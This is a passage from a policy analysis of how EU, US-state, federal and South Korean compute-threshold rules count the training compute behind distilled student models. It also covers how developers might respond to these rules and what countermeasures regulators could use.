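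The Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and Microsoft had asked it to raise the figure to 10^26. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed duties for high-risk systems and banned AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent. Mayer Brown lists no change to the compute thresholds among the law's provisions.

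Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

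The Commission has been able to designate models since August 2025. Neither Mayer Brown's update nor the Commission's FAQ mentions a designated student model or a decision on whether a company's student model continues its teacher's lifecycle.

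## What American and other laws count

The European Commission has an annex on what developers should count. California, New York and Illinois each have two sentences, with nearly the same wording in all three states. The first defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. The second lists some of the compute that developers have to include, but does not mention teachers, distillation or synthetic data. New York had a clause on distillation but repealed it.

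### California's two sentences

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law counts compute used for "the original training run". It also counts compute that the developer later uses to change a "preceding foundation model" through reinforcement learning, fine-tuning or "other material modifications".

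A student that starts from fresh parameters and trains on a teacher's text is not a modification of the teacher in any ordinary sense, because the developer changes nothing in the teacher. The student's first run is its own "original training run", and there is no preceding model. On this reading, the teacher's training does not count toward the student's compute.

The wording leaves some room for a broader reading. The total "shall include" the listed items, and legislators often use "include" to introduce examples rather than a complete list. A regulator could argue that a company trained its student "using" all the compute that contributed to it, including the teacher's. This argument is weak because every listed item is work on the model's own parameters or on those of the model it was built from.

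The statute is less clear about generation compute. It counts "computing for" a training run or for reinforcement learning, which is broader than the operations that update parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model must write answers and something must grade them, so leaving out that compute would be strange. The same reasoning applies to a teacher that scores the student's text in on-policy distillation. It is less convincing for a dataset that a teacher wrote months earlier, because writing it looks more like data collection.

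At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, counting generation compute will rarely change whether a student is a frontier model. The student in the worked example totals 4.48 × 10^24 FLOP with generation included, about 4% of the threshold. The teacher would have to generate about 50 trillion tokens, 25 times as many as it did, for generation alone to put the student over the threshold. As it stands, the student would be a frontier model only if the teacher's training compute, 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, were also counted.

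The phrase about modifying a preceding model would fit fairly well if the student reused its teacher's weights, as it would if the developer had made the 8-billion-parameter student by pruning the teacher and training the result. The teacher's training would then be the original run, and the student's total would be about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer could argue that a model with less than 1% of the original's parameters is a new model. The statute doesn't define "material modifications", so the question would be open.

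SB 53 also counts a person who trained a model as a "frontier developer" only if that person used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the 10^26 test. A small firm that fine-tunes an open model whose training compute exceeded the threshold may therefore have a frontier model without being a frontier developer. The same limit protects a firm that trains a student on text bought from someone else's teacher, because the firm did not itself use the teacher's training compute, even if that compute counted toward the student.

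By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition. It must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It must also consider thresholds in international standards and federal law.

These criteria favour the student-only count over capability-equivalent compute, which a developer can't measure before training. But the legislature also found that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed. Strong student models with frontier teachers could pose that risk.

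### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature took a different approach in 2025. Its original RAISE Act, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model in two ways:

- **Paragraph (a)** covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million.
- **Paragraph (b)** covered a model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model as defined in paragraph (a)", if the compute cost for the distilled model exceeded $5 million.

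Under paragraph (b), the student inherits its teacher's legal status, so the developer doesn't have to add the teacher's compute to the student's total. This avoids double counting and the need to divide the teacher's compute among 20 students. The developer only has to know that the teacher is a frontier model, not exactly how much compute it used.

This makes the result depend entirely on whether the teacher itself crosses the threshold. If a teacher took 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the other figures in the worked example stay the same, full inheritance gives the student about 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP, just above the American threshold. Under paragraph (b) the student inherits nothing, because its teacher is just below. A student of two teachers trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP each also inherits nothing, although full inheritance would give it more than 1.2 × 10^26. If Meta's Behemoth trained on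 30 trillion tokens, it took about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is also below the threshold, so Llama 4 Maverick would have had no status to inherit.

Frontier-model status also passed down only one generation. Paragraph (b) referred back to paragraph (a), and a distilled model did not itself meet paragraph (a). A company could therefore have distilled a frontier model into a middle-sized one and used that to train the model it wanted to sell, which would not have inherited the status.

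The Act defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities". Including a model's output was important, because it brought in students trained on text from a closed model. But each of the other conditions excluded some cases:

- A student as large as its teacher was outside the definition. DeepSeek's V3 is the same size as R1, so R1's text in V3's fine-tuning would not have counted as distillation.
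- On-policy distillation was a borderline case, since some developers implement it as reinforcement learning and could have denied that it was supervised learning.
- A weak student fell outside if its capabilities were not similar to the teacher's. This avoids one of the worst results of full inheritance, but the Act gave no test for similarity, and a developer might not know the answer until training was over.

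The cost floor would have excluded the student in the worked example. The Act defined compute cost as the cost of compute in "the final training run", at average published US cloud prices. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions about utilization (15 to 35%) and price ($1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour), the student's 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP would have cost between $0.6 million and $2.7 million. Even at the lowest utilization, reaching the floor would have required a price above $5.50 per GPU-hour. Writing the student's data cost between $8 million and $67 million on similar assumptions, but this work was not part of the final training run.

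If the teacher had scored all 10 trillion tokens while the student trained, its operations would arguably have been part of the final run, bringing that run's cost to at least $25 million. Storing the same scores beforehand would have kept the cost below $5 million. The developer could therefore have chosen whether its student was a frontier model by deciding when to run the teacher.

The table compares four student models under both wordings. The compute column gives a range from the student's own training compute to the total including data generation, except in the last row, which includes the compute used to train the reused weights.

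| Student | Compute (FLOP) | Frontier model in California? | Frontier model under New York's 2025 text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the worked example | 4.8 × 10^23 to 4.48 × 10^24 | No, unless the teacher's training counts | No, the final run cost too little |
| Same data, 70 billion parameters | 4.2 × 10^24 to 8.2 × 10^24 | No, unless the teacher's training counts | Probably, if about as capable as the teacher |
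| Teacher scores all 10 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^23 to 2.05 × 10^25 | No, unless the teacher's training counts | Depends on whether the teacher ran live |
| Starts from the teacher's pruned weights | about 1.2 × 10^26 | Probably | Probably not, the final run cost too little |

Even at the lowest price and highest utilization, the 70-billion-parameter student would have cost a little over $5 million, just above the floor.

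Under the Act, a student above the floor created duties only if its developer was a "large developer", meaning one that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. The company in the worked example met this test with its teacher alone, which cost at least about $140 million to train. An outside firm that bought text from the teacher and spent $6 million on a student did not meet it, and would have needed more than 16 such students to become a large developer.

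The clause therefore worked best against a company that sold student models trained by an undisclosed teacher. The Act's definition of "deploy" may have covered the teacher too, because it included using a frontier model. It excluded training or developing that model, but did not clearly exclude using it to train another.

An earlier New York State Senate print put the $5 million minimum in the definition of a large developer, so it excluded developers with no frontier model that cost at least that much. Moving the minimum to paragraph (b) excluded individual student models that cost less, even those from the richest companies.

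### Why New York dropped the clause

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her memorandum, she objected to broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments, Senate Bill 8828, on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027.

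The matching bill from the New York State Assembly (2026) repeals the whole of the original article and replaces it. The new definition of a frontier model has California's wording, with no distillation clause and no cost test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the signed law in the same terms. (A summary in the National Law Review, written in anticipation of the amendments, wrongly has the law still covering distilled models.)

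The governor gave general reasons for the rewrite. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) quotes her on building a "unified benchmark" with California, and City & State New York (2025) reported that the rewrite would largely align the two states' laws. The distillation clause probably disappeared because California had nothing like it. Neither account indicates that anyone considered distillation and decided that students of frontier models were safe.

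New York could still issue guidance on counting compute. The law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules to implement it, and California's agency has no comparably broad power, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. The office could explain whether "computing for" a training run includes running a teacher. It would have a harder time restoring inherited status, because that would add models the legislature had just removed from the definition.

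### Illinois and Congress

Illinois became the third state with such a law on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same 10^26 definition, so the worked example has the same answers as in California.

Under one amendment considered by the Illinois General Assembly, an outsider who made a "modified or derivative version" of a frontier model would have counted as a frontier developer only if it met the law's requirements for that version. "Derivative" might have covered a student trained on a teacher's outputs, but the final definitions don't contain the phrase.

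Illinois also requires an annual independent audit of the largest developers, starting in 2028. The auditor checks the company's safety framework, which has to cover all its frontier models. To check this properly, the auditor would need to know which models the company left out and how it counted their compute. Illinois could therefore be the first state where an outsider has to examine how a developer treats a pruned or distilled model.

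In Congress, the main bill with a compute definition is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act. It sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. The count includes the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any "other substantial modification", which the bill defines as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Pruning a teacher and retraining it changes the model itself, so it fits this definition less well than it fits California's undefined "material modifications". Regulators would have 180 days to write criteria.

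The bill would also let regulators raise the compute threshold, but lowering it would require new legislation. Regulators would have to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware, which could justify a change in either direction. A higher threshold makes sense if ordinary models of 10^26 FLOP become common and harmless, but regulators would need a lower threshold, or a different way of counting compute, if distillation gives dangerous abilities to models far below 10^26 FLOP.

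The bill's text is likely to change. In November 2026, Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, released an outline under which more protective state laws would remain in force, but not the full new text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would add disclosure and audit provisions for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Depending on the wording, those provisions could cover a teacher that generates and grades training data without human review.

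Utah's HB 286 also had a 10^26 threshold and died in the state Senate after the White House opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, closely follows the state laws but adds a revenue threshold for frontier developers, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains.

### Earlier American rules and South Korea

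The 10^26 figure goes back to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report on models trained with more compute than that. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. The order contained no rule on teacher models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it a stricter version of SB 53. SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It would also have covered a model made by fine-tuning one of these, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

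New York's distillation clause had much the same structure as SB 1047's fine-tuning clause, in that one model could take on another's legal status above a floor. But under SB 1047, that status passed only through the weights. A student with newly initialized parameters fell outside the fine-tuning clause, however much it had learned from a covered model. Even a pruned student, which keeps some of its teacher's weights, would have needed about 60 times the training in the worked example to reach the floor.

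A federal export rule from January 2025 used a threshold of 10^26 training operations to decide which closed models' weights needed an export licence. The government announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Controlling weight exports does little to prevent distillation, because a foreign developer can train a student on a model's answers without obtaining its weights.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and places safety duties on operators of AI systems above a threshold of cumulative training compute, which the implementing decree sets at 10^26 FLOP. "Cumulative" could cover only the student's own training stages, or it could also include the compute used to generate its training data. On either reading, the student in the worked example is far below the threshold. It exceeds the threshold only if "cumulative" also includes the teacher's training, and that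 one word is weak support for such a broad reading.

### Revenue and spending tests

In California, New York and Illinois, the heaviest duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, has more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's original law used spending on compute instead of revenue. A revenue test doesn't depend on how anyone divides a teacher's compute among its students, so a company can't get below the threshold by training more students.

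The company in the worked example is a frontier developer because of its teacher. If its revenue is high enough, it must publish a safety framework regardless of its students' compute totals. It must also assess the risks of using its frontier models internally and send the state a summary, usually every three months. Using an unreleased teacher to write training data is internal use, so these duties would apply to the teacher even if the company sold only the students.

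But the revenue test only selects companies. Most of the duties apply to those companies' frontier models, so a student's own compute total still matters. Before releasing the teacher, the company must publish a transparency report with a summary of its risk assessments. It probably does not have to publish anything for a student with fresh parameters. If the student later helped someone attack a power grid, the company would probably not have to report it as a "critical safety incident", since the laws define these incidents by reference to frontier models. California encourages reports about other foundation models but does not require them.

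The test also misses rich companies that have only trained student models. A company with $10 billion in revenue could distil a strong model from another firm's teacher and stay outside all three laws, because it has never trained a frontier model. By contrast, a start-up that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP on borrowed money has to publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but doesn't have to write a safety framework.

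The FRONTIER Act would add a spending test. To count as a large frontier developer, a company would need more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. For a second tier, with licensed outside assessors, the revenue and spending thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

Spending is a better guide than revenue to how much a company has invested in a family of models. It also avoids the attribution problem, because each item enters the company's total once, whichever student it was for. Training the teacher, generating the data and training all 20 students in the worked example would cost about $160 million to $800 million in compute. The total would also include experiments, staff and security, which could easily take it past $1 billion.

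However, the bill applies this test only to companies that have trained a frontier model, just as the state laws limit their revenue tests to such companies. A legislature that wanted to avoid attribution altogether would have to drop that condition and apply the duties to all of a qualifying company's capable models. It would then need another way to decide which models count as capable.

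## How each rule would change training pipelines and markets

A compute threshold is what economists call a notch, a cutoff at which obligations jump. In Europe, a developer that declares 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP has no systemic-risk duties, while one that declares 1.01 × 10^25 has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model and manage its risks. The difference continues after release. As Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) point out in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk have no comparable duty to monitor their models on the market or report serious incidents.

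A developer just above the cutoff can train a weaker model, which may be what the regulator wants, or keep the model equally capable and change only which operations count. The attribution rule determines how much the second option costs.

### Student-only and generation-only counts

Suppose a developer plans to train a student with 120 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the student-only count, it can cut the training set to 13.5 trillion tokens and declare 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. It can then use the remaining compute, about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, to have a trillion-parameter teacher write 540 billion tokens, which keeps the total the same. If that text replaces the weakest 4% of the training set, the student may well turn out better than planned.

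The swap costs money because generation uses chips less fully than training does. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions about utilization and prices, the teacher's work would cost between $2 million and $18 million, and the shorter training run would save between $1 million and $6 million. The net cost is small for a company whose teacher cost at least $140 million to train.

Under the generation-only rule, moving work to the teacher no longer lowers the count, so the developer has to reduce the generation compute or get it exempted. The student in the worked example is well below the European threshold. Publishing its data would cut its total from 4.48 × 10^24 to 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP without changing its legal status. But if the developer had kept only one generated token in twelve, the student would be just above the threshold, and these changes would bring it below:

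| Change | Student's total | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 × 10^25 | None |
| Publish all the generated data | 4.8 × 10^23 | None |
| Buy the same text and count only what the seller delivers | 1.28 × 10^24 | None |
| Use a teacher half the size | 5.3 × 10^24 | Probably small for rephrased web pages, larger for hard problems |
| Keep one token in eleven | 9.3 × 10^24 | Slightly worse data |
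| Train the student on a fifth fewer tokens | 9.98 × 10^24 | Slightly weaker |

The changes that lower the compute total most do not affect the student. Publishing the generated text is still a sacrifice, because it would have cost roughly $20 million to $160 million to generate and competitors could use it for free. A company that competes on its data will hesitate, but one whose main advantage is its teacher or its customers may not mind. A company could also train its student first and publish the text a year later, when it has lost most of its commercial value, unless the rule sets a deadline for publishing.

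The outcome is less clear if the developer publishes only the 400 billion tokens it kept, because the other 4.4 trillion would still be private. But even if those counted in full, the student's total would be 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so publishing the kept text would be enough in this case.

Buying the text lowers the total only because the seller's discarded text goes unrecorded. The European guidelines do not exempt private data that a company buys.

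### Full inheritance and proportional shares

Under full inheritance, the student in the worked example totals 1.24 × 10^26 FLOP. To get below 10^25, the developer would have to change the teacher, because no change to the student alone would be enough. With a teacher of 200 billion active parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens, the total would be 6.1 × 10^24. This teacher would have 25 times less training compute than the original, so the student would probably be weaker too, at least on material too hard for a small teacher.

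The developer could also drop distillation and train the student by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as code with tests. Each token would take 64 billion FLOP, 16 billion to generate it and 48 billion to train on it. After its ordinary training, the student could generate and train on about 150 trillion tokens before it reached the European threshold, so the threshold would hardly limit this method. But a small model rarely solves hard problems without help and learns little when it keeps failing, so the developer could end up using more compute to produce a worse student.

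Erben and colleagues warn that thresholds pressure developers to choose methods with low compute counts. This could discourage research into techniques, such as model merging, that take a lot of compute now but could prove useful later.

Developers' other responses to full inheritance depend on the rule's exemptions. If the rule exempts free resources, as Casper and colleagues propose, a developer can switch to an open teacher trained by another company. This weakens the student only if the open teacher is weaker than the one it replaces. If the rule counts only the compute used by a single legal entity, one affiliate can train the teacher and sell the text it generates to another affiliate, with no effect on the student.

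A proportional share based on tokens encourages developers to pad the training set with human-written text. Doubling the student's training set, which lowered the student's total in the earlier example, would add between $0.6 million and $2.7 million in training costs, plus the cost of the text.

### Nominal students and weak test results

If a law divides shared compute equally among students, a developer could bring the family in the worked example below the European threshold by adding a fourteenth student, even a useless one. That student could be a model with 10 million parameters trained on a billion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^16 FLOP, or about five minutes on one H100 chip at 20% of its peak speed.

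Dividing the compute among students by the tokens each used would hardly help. The same tiny model could train on all 400 billion tokens of the teacher's text in about a day and a half, for around $100, and would then get as large a share as any other student. If the regulator instead weighted the shares by each student's own training compute, the tiny model's share would be about a twenty-thousandth of an ordinary student's. A company could still lower its products' totals by training one large student that it never released.

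Under capability-equivalent compute, how a developer classifies its operations doesn't affect the figure. The developer can lower it only by making the student weaker or by making it look weaker in tests. Making it look weaker can cost almost nothing, but it is riskier than publishing a dataset, which is a legal way to plan around a rule. A company that gives a tester a deliberately handicapped model is deceiving the regulator, and its staff or customers may expose it.

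Under any rule that counts training compute, a developer can also train the model with less compute and use more inference compute per request. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much inference compute per request can make up for a roughly 100-fold cut in training compute. A developer 10% above the threshold would need only a small part of this substitution. Pistillo and Villalobos suspect that the method could be uneconomical because the extra cost recurs with every request.

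### Evidence and prediction

Nearly all the effects described in this section are predictions. No published study appears to show that models cluster just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, or that any developer has published a dataset or changed its teacher model to avoid a threshold. Erben and colleagues say there is currently no evidence that hiding compute by combining models would become common.

There are many warnings, some from organizations with an interest in the outcome. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer from the language model developer Cohere, lists gaming among the possible consequences of compute thresholds. *GPAI Consultation*, a reply to the European Commission from the German research institute FIZ Karlsruhe, warns that techniques such as distillation could let models outside the proposed definition of general-purpose AI match or beat models inside it.

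The largest developers have so far gone well past the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, about 20 models appeared to exceed it at the end of 2024. Erben and colleagues note that companies have tended to put efficiency gains into larger models instead of spending less on compute. A frontier company would have to give up a lot of capability to get below the threshold, so any bunching just under it is more likely among medium-sized developers.

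More of those developers are now approaching the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were expected to pass it in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The drafters of the Code of Practice's safety chapter had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26, which would move the notch to richer companies that can more easily afford the duties.

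The Commission's limit for modified models has had little observable effect so far. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that the AI Office assumed no existing modification was large enough to make a company the provider of a model with systemic risk. Companies don't need to take steps to stay below the limit if none are close to it.

Even if developers were bunching, outsiders would struggle to see it. Few models are near either threshold, and many developers don't publish their compute. The estimates are also too rough, because hardware-based and parameter-based figures differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. One method could put a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the other at 1.26 × 10^25.

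Economists have much better data on notches in labour and tax law. In France, many labour rules start to apply when a company reaches 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimated that these rules cost companies the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour, and cost the economy 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (Kleven and Waseem, 2013) studied income tax in Pakistan, where earning slightly more could leave a person with less money after tax. Many taxpayers reported incomes just below the cutoffs, but most of those just above did not respond, even though they would have kept more by earning less.

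AI developers probably find it easier to respond than those taxpayers did, because they plan large training runs carefully and know the expected compute weeks in advance. But a slightly larger model may be worth more to them than avoiding the duties, and we can't tell from the French and Pakistani figures which effect is stronger.

Public disclosure of compute has improved only a little since 2025. That year, Erben and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it allocated compute. In January 2026, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research and development compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million over periods of about a year.

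These filings give amounts of money, not FLOP, so Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of each company's final training runs from other information. In March 2026 they hoped that listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would provide more data. Under the AI Act, developers report their compute figures to the authorities, who are therefore much better placed than outside researchers to check for bunching.

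### Small developers, data sellers and safety teams

Small developers that distil other companies' models have the most to lose from full inheritance. A start-up that trains an 8-billion-parameter student on a frontier model's text would have the same duties as the frontier company but far fewer staff. The frontier company already has to evaluate its own teacher, so a student adds less to its work.

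The start-up may be unable to calculate its total. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* says that the third draft of the Code of Practice expected providers to disclose training compute to the authorities but not to companies further down the chain. Under full inheritance, the start-up would therefore need a default figure from the regulator or a way for its supplier to report the number confidentially.

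Any exemption for public text would benefit publishers of open data, because developers near a compute threshold would prefer public text to text that adds to their count. This could lead to more and better public datasets, which would help small developers and researchers. The risk is that the exemption would also encourage companies to publish text from strong teachers, which can pass on the teachers' abilities to models trained by anyone, including developers in countries with no AI rules.

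Sellers of synthetic data, by contrast, would be at a disadvantage. If a buyer near the threshold can choose between a free public dataset that adds nothing to its count and a private one that adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the private data would have to be much better. The rule would also penalize careful reporting. In the worked example, the buyer must count five times as much generation compute if the seller discloses the text it discarded instead of reporting only the 400 billion tokens it delivered. Some sellers would also have to reveal the size of their teacher, which they may regard as a trade secret. To avoid this, they could give buyers only the total generation compute and let an auditor check it.

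Companies that keep their largest model internal do well under the student-only count and the generation-only rule, because the teacher's training never enters the total of anything they sell. This conflicts with a principle that Meyers and colleagues call value-chain neutrality. They argue that regulation should not favour one way of organizing AI development over another without a clear justification, such as accountability. (Amazon and Microsoft were among the organizations that supported the project or contributed to it, but the authors state that the views are their own.)

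Full inheritance is also biased, because it favours ordinary training over distillation. A regulator could justify that preference if it cared mainly about the capabilities a student acquires from its teacher, but it would have to accept the burden on small developers.

Safety teams also use generated data, for example to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Casper and colleagues would let developers leave work that only reduces risks to society out of the compute count if they give a justification an auditor can check. *Key concerns* adds that companies modifying someone else's model may avoid small safety changes if these could push the combined compute over the threshold.

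Erben and colleagues oppose exemptions for safety work because it is hard to separate from capabilities work, and safety techniques can also make a model more capable. Casper and colleagues recognize the same problem, which they call "safetywashing", but think auditable reports would help.

Generating data such as refusal examples usually takes little compute. If the trillion-parameter teacher in the worked example generated 10 billion tokens of them, it would use 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.2% of the European threshold. A cutoff for small items would exempt nearly all such data without anyone having to judge its purpose. The 20% cutoff that Erben and colleagues propose for detailed tracking looks too generous for this. A developer that tracked 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used another 2.2 × 10^24 without tracking it, which would put the true total above the threshold of 10^25. A cutoff of 1 or 2%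 would leave much less room for avoidance.

### Countermeasures

Exemptions for open data and models are easier to defend if they come with a time limit and a strict definition of "open". Casper and colleagues suggest a six-month limit for a developer's own releases, under which a company would have to delay its student or give up the exemption. For open-source models, European guidance already requires a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, which excludes licences that allow only research or impose special terms above a certain number of users. Without a similar test for data, a company could claim the exemption for a published dataset that no competitor was allowed to use.

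Casper and colleagues treat several legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer, so two partners can't avoid a threshold by having one release a half-trained model openly and the other finish training it. This works only if the partners have a contract. A stricter rule could cover any companies under common ownership, and large groups already have the necessary records. Extending the rule to all data suppliers would heavily burden a start-up that buys text from a dozen small firms.

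Casper and colleagues also want developers to submit itemized reports, much as companies do in financial accounting. The report would explain every estimate and every exemption. For the student in the worked example, with the refusal examples added, a report under the generation-only rule could look like this:

| Item | Compute | Source of the figure | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.8 × 10^23 | Parameters and tokens | Counted |
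| Generated text that the developer kept | 8 × 10^23 | Generation logs | Counted |
| Generated text that it discarded | 3.2 × 10^24 | Generation logs | Counted |
| Refusal examples | 2 × 10^22 | Generation logs | Safety exemption claimed |
| Training the teacher | 1.2 × 10^26 | The developer's own records | Not counted |

A regulator with this report could calculate the total under several other rules without asking for new data, which would be useful if the law changed. It could also see how much the developer had left out. A company that trained both models would have little extra work, but one that bought its data would have to fill some rows with estimates. Casper and colleagues would allow estimates if the developer explains its method, and they suggest that regulators publish guidance on estimation methods and acceptable error margins.

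Itemized reports are only useful if someone can check them. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing them with cloud providers' records of how many chips each customer rented and for how long. These records would cover compute for both data generation and training. But a developer could split its work among several providers, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Protected channels for whistleblowers would be easier to set up and could reveal a deliberately mislabelled training run that wouldn't appear in any log.

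Casper and colleagues also propose separate thresholds for compute and cost, so that exceeding either one creates duties. Machine-generated data takes a lot of compute but is cheap, while human-written data is expensive but takes no compute, so a developer that switches between them to get below one threshold may exceed the other. A cost threshold also helps with bought data, because the buyer has an invoice even if it knows nothing about the teacher. It also makes publishing a dataset a much less useful way to avoid duties, because the developer has still spent the money.

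Erben and colleagues see little advantage in cost thresholds. They cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million. But a dollar buys roughly 1.35 times as much compute each year, so after three years the same $7 million would buy about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. It is also unclear whether the total should include salaries and experiments. Casper and colleagues exclude human labour from their definition of development, which leaves some doubt about whether a company would have to count what it pays its own writers to produce training text.

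A cost threshold at that level would also cover many more students. Generating the data in the worked example would cost at least $8 million, so the student would exceed a $7 million threshold even though its compute is less than half of 10^25 FLOP. The regulator would need to set the threshold much higher and count the cost of data generation, which the cost test in New York's repealed distillation clause left out.

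Legislators could also borrow the general anti-avoidance rule from tax law, which lets tax authorities disregard an arrangement if its main purpose is to gain a tax advantage. A similar rule for compute would work well against a tiny fourteenth student that nobody uses, or an affiliate that exists only to sell text to its parent company. It would be much less effective against a smaller teacher or a published dataset, because a developer can usually give a genuine business reason for either.

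Such a clause would also make it harder for honest developers to know in advance whether the law covers their model. Erben and colleagues stress that developers need stable rules because their plans can run for several years. They describe a company that trains a model with a technique the rules do not count, then sees the definition change before release. A regulator could reduce this problem by giving binding advice before training starts and applying new counting rules only to later training runs.
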